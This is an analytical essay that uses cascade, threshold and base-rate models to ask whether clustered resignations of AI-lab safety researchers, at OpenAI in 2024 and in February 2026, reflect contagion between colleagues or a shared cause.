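Suppose members of a safety team are deciding whether to leave, and leaving is right only if the lab ignores warnings. They start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does, and each person's evidence is right 70% of the time. The first person's evidence suggests that the lab ignores warnings, so she leaves. The second person's evidence agrees, so he leaves too. If his evidence had disagreed, it would have cancelled out hers, and he would have tossed a coin.

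The third person saw a manager delay a launch because of a bad test result, which suggests that the lab listens. But two people have already left. Even allowing for the possibility that the second decided by tossing a coin, she should put the chance that the lab ignores warnings at about 57%, so she leaves too. The fourth person can work out that she would have left whatever she had seen, so he learns nothing from her exit. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. All ten may leave because of what the first two did, without the others ever hearing about the delayed launch.

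The model also shows how often this goes wrong. After the first two people have chosen, the group has entered a correct informational cascade with probability $p(1+p)/2$. With probability $p(1-p)$ the two have made opposite choices, and the next pair starts afresh. Adding up over many pairs, the probability that the group ends up making the right choice is

$$\frac{p(1+p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

When each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, this process leads to the right choice about 75% of the time, hardly better than the 70% each person could manage alone. If nine people shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be right about 90% of the time. The opposite mistake can also happen. If the first two people stay, everyone else may stay too, even though the lab really does ignore warnings.

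In the model, everyone else follows when the best-informed person chooses first. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider this result unrealistically extreme and expect only that such a person would have disproportionate influence. In a lab, this person might be the head of a testing team, whose exit would then influence colleagues more than a new recruit's would.

Because an informational cascade depends on so little evidence, a small amount of new public information can stop it, however many people have already joined. One example is a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers. None used a new hybrid seed in 1945 and 60% did by 1947, but two years later the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers decided the corn tasted worse. The growers could return to their old seed, but a researcher who regrets resigning may find that the job is gone, so new information would mainly help people who had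 not yet left.

Two of the model's assumptions fit a safety team poorly. First, people in the model see each other's choices but never hear the reasons, while researchers talk constantly. If researchers share their evidence as well as their decisions, enough contrary evidence will eventually change the group's mind. An informational cascade is therefore more likely when leavers cannot explain themselves, perhaps because their reasons involve confidential work. Second, the model treats decisions to stay as being as visible as decisions to leave. In a real lab, everyone hears about a resignation, but few people hear about a colleague who seriously considered resigning but stayed. Staff who overlook these unseen decisions to stay will give exits too much weight.

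If exits spread by this route, people with less inside knowledge would leave after people with more. Some later leavers would have thought fairly well of the lab before the earlier exits, and would give those exits as a reason they changed their minds.

### Contacts and job offers

The evidence on contacts is better, because employment records show where people went. *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages* (Caldwell and Harmon, 2019) uses monthly records on employees of Danish companies from 2008 to 2016. Ten more new positions at the firms that now employed a worker's former colleagues raised the worker's chance of changing jobs that month by 15%, from about 1% to about 1.15%.

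The effect is small, but nearly all the extra moves were to firms where a former colleague worked. Shared skills do not seem to explain this. People who once worked together may suit the same employers, but if that were the reason, new positions at the firms of a worker's *future* colleagues should have had a similar effect, and Caldwell and Harmon found no sign of one. The former colleagues in the study include people whom a worker had left behind at an earlier employer, so the result is not only about following leavers.

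A contact elsewhere can also lead to a raise. In the Danish data, workers who stayed gained about a fifth as much in earnings as those who moved, and outside opportunities had to improve more to make someone leave than to raise their pay. The effect on pay was twice as large for professionals with specialised skills as for technicians. A safety researcher with a friend at a rival lab might therefore use the connection to negotiate.

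Lin, Miano and Mo (2025), in *Coworker Influence on Job Choice*, surveyed 2,721 American employees in 2024 and asked which industries their former colleagues had gone to. People whose former colleagues had all gone to one industry rated their chance of getting an offer there 11 percentage points higher than people with no former colleagues in it (the average was 41%). They were also 33 points more likely to consider applying (the average was 52%). Few people are at either extreme, so a smaller change is more realistic. If one former colleague in ten moved to an industry, the same figures would imply increases of about one point and three points respectively.

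The survey also showed people pairs of imaginary jobs. Having a contact who actively helped with the application raised their expected chance of an offer more than any of the differences in pay, skill or flexibility. These are only questionnaire answers, but they suggest that someone who leaves makes former colleagues more aware of another job and makes it seem easier to get.

Current colleagues' previous jobs can also affect where people go when they leave. *Does Mobility Beget Mobility?* (Lin and Mo, 2025) found in German records that people changing jobs were 12 percentage points more likely to move to a given sector if all of their colleagues had come from it than if none had. The average chance of moving to any one sector was 7%. Since this figure covers only people who changed jobs, it is evidence about where they went more than whether they left. The finding also means that hiring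 from a university or a rival could make a lab's departing staff more likely to go there, even if no one has left for it before.

Of the five routes, contacts should leave the clearest evidence, because later leavers would join the same employers as earlier ones. But a rival that set out to hire six people from one team could produce the same pattern without any of them influencing the others.

### More work and less influence

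Porter (2021) points out in *How Leaders can Disrupt the Spread of Turnover* that departures can delay projects and increase the workload of everyone who remains. *A Two Phase Longitudinal Model Of A Turnover Event* describes a sudden drop in a team's performance after an exit, followed by a gradual recovery. If extra work drives people out, most later exits should happen before the team has recovered, and the people who took over the leaver's tasks should be the most likely to go.

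After sudden deaths at German firms, the remaining workers received raises and became more likely to stay, so extra work alone may not drive people out. Safety staff may care more about losing influence, which a raise doesn't restore. If five people regularly argue for delaying risky launches and three leave, managers can overrule the other two more easily, and after losing a few arguments those two may decide there is little point in staying. A new hire could run the departed colleagues' tests within months but might need years to earn the same trust from executives. Exits that spread this way would tend to follow decisions that went against the team, and would come mostly from the people who had opposed those decisions.

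### The loss of a leader

A good team leader obtains computing power, defends slow research and makes sure warnings reach executives. When that person leaves, the team may lose this support even if its tasks don't change.

Li, Hausknecht and Dragoni (2020) studied leaders' departures at 287 locations of an American hospitality company. When a high-performing leader left, voluntary turnover rose immediately and kept rising. They argue that a leader's exit makes employees uncertain, and that employees use what they know about the old and new leaders to predict what work will be like. Discussion among colleagues can add to the effect. In Pieper's research on retail managers, employees shared information to work out what a departure meant for them, and the group's opinion could start to develop on its own, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln.

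Exits that spread this way would come from people who had worked under the leader, whatever their rank or friendships, and could continue for many months. Fewer people would have a reason to leave if the successor could get the same resources and attention from executives.

### A team of ten

Whatever the route, some people need more persuading to leave than others. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that such differences can greatly affect what a group does. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but he also mentioned migration and people's reluctance to be the first to leave a boring lecture.

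In a hypothetical safety team of ten people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must leave before they do too. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 leaves without any prompting. That departure is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to leave, two departures are enough for the next person, and so on until all ten have left.

If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still leaves, but the other nine stay because each is waiting for at least two exits and there has been only one.

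In general, let $r_t$ be the share of the team that has left after $t$ rounds, and let $F(r)$ be the share whose threshold is $r$ or lower. Then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

and the exits stop once $F(r) = r$. In the first team, one exit in ten ($r = 0.1$) is enough for two people in ten, so the process continues. In the second it is enough only for the person who has already gone.

The two teams hold almost the same opinions. The average threshold is 4.5 in the team that loses everyone and 4.6 in the team that loses one member, a difference that no staff survey would detect. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A team that has emptied may not have been much unhappier than one that lost a single person.

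The second team is also less stable than it looks, because one exit unrelated to the lab could set off eight others. Suppose its most loyal member, whose threshold is 9, leaves because a partner has found work abroad. Two people have now gone, so both people with a threshold of 2 leave. That makes four, which is enough for the people with thresholds of 3 and 4 to leave, and soon the whole team has left.

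Real people don't have such exact thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) ran simulations in which people sometimes acted too early or too late. In groups of 1,000, small differences in membership then stopped mattering, and nearly everyone joined in every time. But groups of ten remained hard to predict. After 100 rounds, the share who had joined varied between groups with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 27 when thresholds were exact. The simulated people could drop out again, whereas someone who has resigned usually can't take it back. Still, the results suggest that Granovetter's warning applies more to a small safety team than to a whole company.

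### How large a cluster can one exit cause?

A simpler calculation ignores individual thresholds and uses an average. Let $R$ be the number of further exits that each exit causes. One exit then causes $R$ more, which cause $R^2$ more, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the average size of the whole cluster, including the first exit, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

If $R$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. A chain of exits may still end by chance, but otherwise it continues until too few people remain who could follow or conditions change.

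| $R$ | Average cluster from one exit | Chance that nobody follows the first leaver | Independent exits behind a total of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (the retailer's average) | 1.3 | 79% | About 8 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 74% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 2 |

The chances in the third column assume that each follow-on exit happens independently of the others. Even at $R = 0.8$, nobody follows the first leaver in almost half of cases, and a few large clusters pull the average up to five. Two labs where exits are equally contagious could therefore have very different records.

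The last column shows why we can't tell from the number of exits how many were prompted by earlier ones. If ten people left, three or eight of them might have followed colleagues out, with the rest leaving for their own reasons.

Small changes in $R$ matter more as it gets closer to 1. An increase from 0.3 to 0.4 adds about a quarter of a person to the average cluster, while an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it from five people to ten. The formula overestimates cluster size in small teams because each exit leaves fewer people who could follow.

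### What would raise or lower R among safety staff?

One can only infer how the circumstances of safety staff affect $R$. Shared beliefs probably raise it, because a reason that persuades one person to leave is likely to persuade colleagues who think alike. But colleagues who have seen the same evidence learn less from each other's exits. Similar views can also mean similar thresholds, which may keep a team together for a while. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody will go first. A like-minded safety team could lose nobody for a year and then lose most of its members in a month.

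Close friendships could also encourage or discourage exits. *The development of a process model of collective turnover* (Bartunek, Ferris and colleagues, 2008) draws on three cases in which people left an organisation together. Several members were unhappy about something that nobody had resolved. Because the groups were close-knit and thought themselves superior to others, private complaints turned into a shared view of the organisation. People left once they saw no hope of improvement, had other opportunities and faced few constraints. A tight group of safety researchers who believe they understand the risks better than their managers do could easily go the same way. But friends are also a reason to stay, so friendship may make the first exit less likely and later ones more likely, since each departure leaves fewer friends behind.

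The small number of employers should lower $R$ among people who object to how the whole industry handles safety, because moving to another lab wouldn't solve their problem. It could raise $R$ among people who object only to their own lab, because they are likely to have a former colleague at each of the few places they could go.

Strong demand for AI researchers probably increases $R$, because it gives staff the other opportunities that Bartunek and colleagues consider necessary. Some of the effect may be higher pay rather than more exits, as it was in Denmark.

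$R$ is also unlikely to stay constant. The same team might have an $R$ of 0.3 under a leader whom executives listen to and 0.8 after that leader leaves. The average size of a cluster started by one resignation would then rise from 1.4 people to five.

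## Were the clusters at AI labs contagion or common cause?

In 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff left within about eight months, far more than chance would produce. Most of them probably left because they shared the view that the company had turned away from their work, especially after its board crisis in November 2023. A few may have followed colleagues out. The February 2026 resignations at two companies look more like a coincidence that the press turned into one story. The evidence for both judgements is thin, because the labs don't publish records of who left and when.

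### What chance would produce

Imagine a safety team of 30 people with a yearly turnover of 20%. Nobody influences anybody else, and the lab replaces each leaver immediately, so the team stays at 30. If each person has an 80% chance of staying for a year, the chance $q$ of leaving in any given month follows from

$$(1-q)^{12} = 0.8, \qquad q \approx 0.0184$$

About one person therefore leaves every two months. The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly $k$ people leave in the same month:

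$$P(k) = \binom{30}{k} q^k (1-q)^{30-k}$$

There is a 57.2% chance that nobody leaves, a 32.2% chance that one person does, an 8.8% chance that two do and a 1.8% chance that three or more do.

Such a month is rare, but a team has many months in which it could happen. Over three years, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0175)^{36} \approx 0.47$$

where 0.0175 is the 1.8% before rounding. Almost half of all such teams would lose three people in a single month at some point, without a scandal, a bad manager or any contagion. Outsiders also watch several teams at once. Among ten teams like this one, the chance that at least one has such a month within a single year is 88%.

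The 20% is an assumption, so the calculation should use real rates. The best-known come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles. It found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If people left at a steady rate, OpenAI lost about 18% of these hires a year.

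Nolan obtained figures that allow a second estimate from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 of them for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. Since 2022, the number in these roles has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. At that rate, if OpenAI started a year with 100 such people, it would end with 197. It gains a net 4.7 people for each exit, so a gain of 97 implies about 21 exits, or 14% of the average headcount. The same calculation gives about 4% for Anthropic. Both results are rough because they combine a growth rate for several years with a hiring ratio for one.

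| Team of 30 that loses staff at the rate of | Yearly turnover | Chance that three or more leave in a given month | Chance of at least one such month in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 20% | 1.8% | 47% |
| OpenAI (SignalFire) | 18% | 1.3% | 38% |
| OpenAI (from Zeki's figures) | 14% | 0.6% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind (SignalFire) | 12% | 0.4% | 12% |
| Anthropic (SignalFire) | 11% | 0.3% | 9% |
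| Anthropic (from Zeki's figures) | 4% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

By comparison, engineers at a dozen large technology companies leave at about 9% a year, according to SignalFire (2026).

So the same cluster is much stronger evidence at one lab than at another. Three exits in a month from a team of 30 would be unremarkable at OpenAI, but at Anthropic they would suggest that something had happened.

None of these rates is specific to safety staff, and people can be slow to update their LinkedIn profiles. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warns that the labs' small headcounts and short histories make their retention hard to assess.

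A third count for OpenAI is much lower. During the board crisis, most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed an open letter supporting Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sherwood News had a data company look up 702 of the signers for *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*, and only 41 had left by September 2024. That is about 6% in ten months, or 7% a year. But the signers were probably happier than the average employee. The 18% is the safest rate to use when testing whether the 2024 exits were chance, because a higher ordinary rate makes a cluster more likely to occur by chance.

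### OpenAI, November 2023 to August 2024

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI fired Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who was also OpenAI's chief scientist and co-led its Superalignment team, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, and Altman soon returned. Sutskever and several other directors gave up their seats. Lawfare wrote that it was the board's safety-focused members who ended up losing their jobs.

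The Superalignment team was already short of computing power, or soon would be. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received close to that amount. Managers also routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets.

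OpenAI never made clear how it would calculate the share. One of Kahn's sources said the team didn't know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. On that reading, OpenAI might not have broken its promise by May 2024, though this probably wouldn't have reassured a team that couldn't run its experiments.

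People had begun to leave by February. The table lists the safety staff whose exits the press reported up to late August.

| When (2024) | Who left | Work at OpenAI | Where they went, if reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | William Saunders | Superalignment | |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe | Governance and policy | O'Keefe to the Institute for Law & AI |
| By mid-May | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment | |
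| 14 May | Ilya Sutskever | Joint head of Superalignment | His own company, Safe Superintelligence |
| 14 May | Jan Leike | Joint head of Superalignment | Anthropic |
| After mid-May | Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov | AGI safety | |
| By August | John Schulman, Steven Bills | AGI safety | Anthropic |

At least one of these exits was not a resignation, since OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information, according to Fortune (2024).

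Leike posted "I resigned" immediately after Sutskever announced his departure. Three days later he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

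The table lists 15 departures, so Kokotajlo's estimate that about 14 of 30 people had left by August seems right, although he was a critic of the company and gave only approximate numbers.

#### Could it have been chance?

At OpenAI's average rate, each person had a 12.5% chance of leaving within eight months, and a group of 30 would have lost about four. The chance of losing 14 or more was about 1 in 220,000. If safety staff ordinarily left at twice the company's rate, the chance would still be 0.4%.

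Selective reporting can't explain this cluster. Journalists choose the most striking team to write about, which makes a reported cluster look less likely than it was, but even among a thousand such teams, the chance of finding one that had lost so many people would be less than 1%.

But this only rules out people leaving independently at the ordinary rate. A shared reason for leaving and people following one another out would both produce far more than four departures.

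#### Signs of a common cause

The open letter of November 2023 recorded people's attitudes before any of these exits. Sherwood News notes that many of the prominent researchers and executives who later left had not signed it. Some may have been away that weekend, and both Schulman and Bills did sign. But if the missing signatures reflected doubts about Altman, those doubts came before the resignations, so watching colleagues leave can't have caused them.

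The letter also helps rule out causes that affected the whole company. A general boom in job offers should have drawn away many kinds of staff, but only about 6% of the signers left, while AGI safety lost nearly half its people.

Their stated reasons agree fairly well. Leike complained about computing power and about safety giving way to "shiny products". Kokotajlo told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized", and that the removal of three safety-minded directors had "sort of sealed the deal" for him. He also said the exits in general had "not been like a coordinated thing". But he could only guess at most of his colleagues' reasons, and Sutskever gave a very different account in public, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

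Five of Kahn's sources said access to computing power worsened after the board crisis, which would make the crisis the main turning point. One disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the beginning. Kokotajlo's doubts also predated the crisis. The common cause may therefore have been a longer decline in the team's standing, which the crisis sped up and made obvious.

#### Signs of contagion

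Leike's resignation is the best candidate for one exit causing another. Bloomberg reported that week that Sutskever's departure was the last straw for him. Leike is unlikely to have decided within minutes of Sutskever's announcement, so he probably knew beforehand that Sutskever was leaving or had already made up his mind. His own explanation describes a long disagreement, so even here the earlier exit probably affected when he resigned more than whether he did.

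The exits that followed look more like contagion. *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, published by The Decoder, counted the exits between November and mid-May. Excluding the two team heads, five people left in those six months. Another eight left over the next three and a half months, so the monthly number roughly tripled while the group was shrinking. In the employment records Stehlík studied, the risk of quitting roughly doubled after a direct manager resigned.

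OpenAI dissolved the team in the same week that its heads resigned, which makes it hard to separate the causes of later departures. Those who left later had lost their managers, their team and perhaps their projects all at once. Kokotajlo said some of the reassigned staff could still do similar work, so the reorganisation may not have pushed everyone out.

Of the five routes by which exits could spread, the loss of a leader fits best, but the team in practice lost its leader before he formally resigned. Kahn's sources considered Sutskever the only person on the team with enough influence to win computing power for it, and said he had no part in running it after the board crisis, six months before his resignation. A study that used his resignation date would class the February and April exits as coming before the leader's departure, when in practice they came after it.

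The evidence for the other routes is weaker:

- **Contacts.** Leike joined Anthropic in May, and Schulman and Bills went there later. But former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, and SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. All three could have found the way there without each other's help.
- **Learning from exits.** Leike's public criticism may have told staff in other departments something new. His own team already knew about the refused requests.
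- **Less influence.** Each exit left fewer people to argue for safety, which fits Kokotajlo's description of people giving up. So does a team that was losing its influence anyway.
- **Comparison with similar colleagues.** The leavers ranged from a co-founder to policy researchers, so exits don't seem to have spread mainly among people of the same rank.

On a rough estimate, about four of the 14 exits would have occurred at the ordinary rate. If contagion was as strong as among the retailer's shop workers, it would account for two or three more, leaving seven or eight for the common cause. But if each exit led to another 0.5 exits on average, contagion would account for seven and the common cause for only three. We can't tell from the numbers alone which split is right. The case for a mainly common cause depends on the missing signatures, the stated reasons and the shortage of computing power,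 all of which came before most of the exits.

### February 2026

The second case involves fewer people and more companies. On Monday 9 February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and posted a two-page letter. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left the same day and announced it on Wednesday in an essay for the *New York Times*. That Wednesday, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team.

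Sharma had been at Anthropic since August 2023 and planned to study poetry after leaving. He wrote in his letter that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI or bioweapons, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He also wrote that the team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).

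Hitzig had a much more specific concern about the advertisements OpenAI had begun to show in ChatGPT, where people confide their medical fears and relationship problems. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles, but feared that the need for revenue would give the company strong reasons to break them later. She did not object to advertising as such, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

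The Mission Alignment team's case was also different, because its members only changed jobs within OpenAI. According to Data Phoenix, the team had promoted the company's mission and checked that internal operations were consistent with it. Achiam, its leader, said that its research was "wrapping up". Platformer reported that the company had disbanded the team "in recent weeks", so managers had decided to do this before either researcher resigned in public.

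#### What contagion between companies would require

Hitzig and Sharma left on the same day, so neither could have been reacting to the other's announcement. An essay in a national newspaper also takes time to write and edit. One exit could have caused the other only if one of them had learned of the other's plans before deciding to leave. They might have known each other, since people in AI safety often have friends at several labs, but no public account mentions any contact between them.

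The first exit would also have had to matter to someone at a different employer. A resignation may show teammates that their managers ignore warnings, but it reveals much less to people at other companies. A researcher who leaves OpenAI over advertisements gives someone at Anthropic no reason to think worse of Anthropic, which had just run Super Bowl commercials promising that its chatbot, Claude, would carry none. Contagion between labs would be more plausible if the first person to leave objected to the whole industry or offered the second a job. Sharma's reasons were broad enough, but Hitzig's weren't, and neither announced a new venture the other might join.

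A common cause is more plausible inside OpenAI. A week before these events, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) cited ten current and former employees who said the company had moved resources from experimental research to ChatGPT. The advertisements and the end of Mission Alignment could both have followed from the same commercial priorities. That would connect Hitzig with the reassigned team, but not with Sharma.

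Departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week need less explaining, because they would sometimes coincide by chance. With about 200 safety staff leaving at the company's average rate, OpenAI would lose at least one in about 54% of weeks. If Anthropic had 100 safety staff, a number chosen only for illustration, it would lose at least one in about 19% of weeks at its own average rate. Both companies would then lose someone in the same week about 10% of the time, or five times a year. Most such weeks pass without comment, because people seldom leave with an open letter or a newspaper essay.

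#### Did press attention make the cluster?

News coverage largely created the appearance of a cluster in 2026 by grouping departures with different circumstances. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four leading figures who had left within a week, and described key safety people leaving over ethical concerns. Two of the four were xAI co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, whose farewells sounded friendly, though Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out. The article also mentioned a safety executive whom OpenAI had fired in early January, on grounds she disputes. Her dismissal became part of that week's news because the *Wall Street Journal* reported it on the Tuesday.

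Without these additions, the cluster consists of two safety researchers who resigned on the same day for different reasons, and a team that OpenAI had already disbanded. The press made these events look more closely related than they were by reporting them together.

Attention also varies far more than the exits do. Leike's post of May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter had about 1 million in two days. Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Much of what Coxon said was familiar, and Lichtenberg partly attributes the difference to timing, since the public had by then turned against data centres. He also cites the availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

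Press coverage may increase the number of reported departures even when the actual number stays the same. After one famous resignation, journalists look for others, and they report exits that would have gone unnoticed a month earlier as part of a trend.

Publicity might also cause exits, because a post with 100 million views reaches almost everyone in the field. But people who agree with a leaver don't always leave too. Three safety researchers at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon's account while still working there.

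### Other explanations to check

Money can lead colleagues to leave at the same time even if they don't influence each other. Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in shares that become theirs over time, so people who joined together may reach the same milestone together. Employees of private companies also rarely get a chance to sell their shares, so several may wait for the same sale before leaving. On 4 February 2026, five days before Sharma left, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic was arranging such a sale.

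Anthropic's share sale is a weak explanation for the exits that week. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reports that former employees could also take part if they had worked there for at least a year. Employees who met that condition didn't have to stay until the sale, although some may have found it easier to resign once they expected the cash. At OpenAI in 2024, money may have discouraged people from leaving, since those who left and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement risked losing their shares.

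Offers from rivals are a stronger candidate for a common cause, particularly for quiet exits. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Nolan. Current and former DeepMind staff also mentioned the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, January 2026) reported that Anthropic was still drawing alignment researchers away from OpenAI, and that Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead, had just left. A recruiting campaign like this can empty a team even if its members never discuss leaving. It doesn't explain the departures of Hitzig or Sharma, who left in protest or to do something else.

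Reorganisations affect many people on the same day, so they are the easiest common cause to mistake for contagion. But if exits begin before a reorganisation, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the reorganisation can't explain the first ones. It may be a response to them, because a team that has lost both its heads is an obvious candidate for merging with another.

Rapid growth makes clusters more likely even if the turnover rate stays the same. During 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. OpenAI had about 1,700 by September 2024. If the invented team of 30 doubles in size and its turnover stays at 20%, the chance that three or more people leave in a given month rises more than fivefold, from 1.8% to 9.9%, even though nobody is less content. Growth may also change who leaves, since people who joined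 a small research organisation can find themselves in a large company that sells products.

### The data that would settle it

Four kinds of records would make a proper test possible. Monthly team rosters would show who could have left but didn't. Exact exit dates, preferably with the day each person gave notice, would show the order of departures. A record of who worked closely with whom would show whether exits followed personal ties. The dates of share sales, reorganisations and refused requests for computing power would let researchers account for shared shocks.

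Working ties between colleagues are the most useful evidence for telling contagion from common cause. Everyone on the Superalignment team experienced the same shortage of computing power. If that alone drove people out, a leaver's closest collaborators should have been no more likely to go next than anyone else on the team. If exits spread from person to person, those collaborators should have left sooner and more often. Co-author lists could partly substitute for records of who worked together. The test would still be imperfect, because close collaborators also tend to share opinions.

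None of the labs has published such records. Attempts to reconstruct them from outside are still very small. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* found only 27 publicly reported moves between six leading labs from January 2025 to late August 2026. When it lacked an exact starting month, it used the month the news came out. Telling contagion from common cause depends on knowing who decided first, so an error of a few weeks can reverse the answer.

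## What can an outsider infer from a cluster?

Outsiders usually can't tell why a cluster happened, but they may still want to know whether the lab's safety is getting worse. A departure is evidence of this only to the extent that departures are more likely at labs where safety is getting worse than at labs where it isn't. If researchers leave both kinds of lab equally often, perhaps because rivals pay well, another departure isn't evidence that safety is getting worse.

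Evidence from other workplaces suggests that an exit with no ordinary explanation is a real but weak warning. The evidence a departing employee can provide usually matters more than how many people left.

### From one exit to three

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that safety at a lab is getting worse, and that a given researcher is 2.5 times as likely to leave if it is. Both numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

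$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{exit} \mid \text{getting worse})}{P(\text{exit} \mid \text{not getting worse})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which here is 2.5. A 20% chance means odds of one to four, or 0.25. One exit raises the odds to 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, or a chance of about 38%.

If two more researchers leave, each for their own reasons, the outsider can multiply the odds by 2.5 twice more, which raises them to 3.9, or a chance of about 80%. But if those two left only because the first one did, they would probably have followed at either kind of lab. Their exits then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance stays at 38%.

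| What each of the two later exits adds | Likelihood ratio of each | Chance that safety is getting worse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because they followed the first | 1 | 38% |
| A little | 1.3 | 51% |
| As much as the first | 2.5 | 80% |

The same three exits can mean different things depending on how much each departure influenced the others, which nobody outside the lab can measure. In an informational cascade, later leavers may even have seen evidence that the lab behaves well and left anyway.

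A common cause also complicates the sum. If three people resign because managers refused them computing power, their resignations are all evidence of the same fact. Once an outsider is confident of that fact, a fourth resignation for the same reason adds little. For OpenAI in 2024, an outsider can probably learn more about the state of safety work from the accounts of refused requests that Kahn collected than from the number of people who left.

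The calculation also leaves out everyone who stayed. A likelihood ratio of 2.5 could mean that each researcher has a 5% chance of leaving in a given month at a lab whose safety is getting worse, and a 2% chance at a lab where it isn't. Each researcher who stays is then very slight evidence that things are fine, since 95% stay at the first lab and 98% at the second. This evidence adds up across a team of 30, so if nobody leaves in a month, the outsider's estimate should fall from 20% to 9%. One exit leaves it at 20%, because a team of that size loses somebody in almost half of all months even when nothing is wrong. Two exits raise it to 40% and three to 63%, again assuming that people decide independently.

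The 38% is therefore right for someone who was already following one particular researcher who then left, but too high for someone who watches a whole team and reacts to the first departure.

### Directors who leave unexpectedly

Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for AI labs. One of the closest substitutes comes from research on independent directors, who sit on a company's board and oversee the firm without working for it. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) tests whether trouble follows when they leave.

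In the 2015 version of the study, Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined 7,154 director departures from American listed companies between 1999 and 2010. Most had an ordinary explanation, usually age. The researchers therefore estimated each director's chance of staying another year from the director's age, attendance and other jobs and, in one version, the firm's recent results. They counted a departure as a surprise if the estimated chance of staying was above 75%. About 30% of departures were surprises by this measure.

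They then looked for four kinds of bad event over the next 12 months: a correction to the firm's accounts because of irregularities, a class action for securities fraud, an acquisition that investors disliked, or an extreme monthly fall in the share price. At least one happened in 18.8% of cases overall. The chance was about three percentage points higher, or roughly 22%, after a surprise departure, but no higher after an expected one.

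A rise from 18.8% to 22% implies a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. In the example above, that ratio would raise the estimate from 20% to 23% after one exit and to 30% after three independent exits. Anyone who treats a safety employee's resignation as 2.5 times as likely at a lab in decline is assuming that it is much stronger evidence than a director's resignation.

Some of the individual effects look larger in relative terms. The chance of an irregular restatement rose by a quarter, but this was an increase of only 0.4 percentage points from a base of 1.57%. Investors underreacted to surprise departures at first. Share prices fell by 0.4% to 0.7% on average around the announcement, then lagged behind other firms' over the following year.

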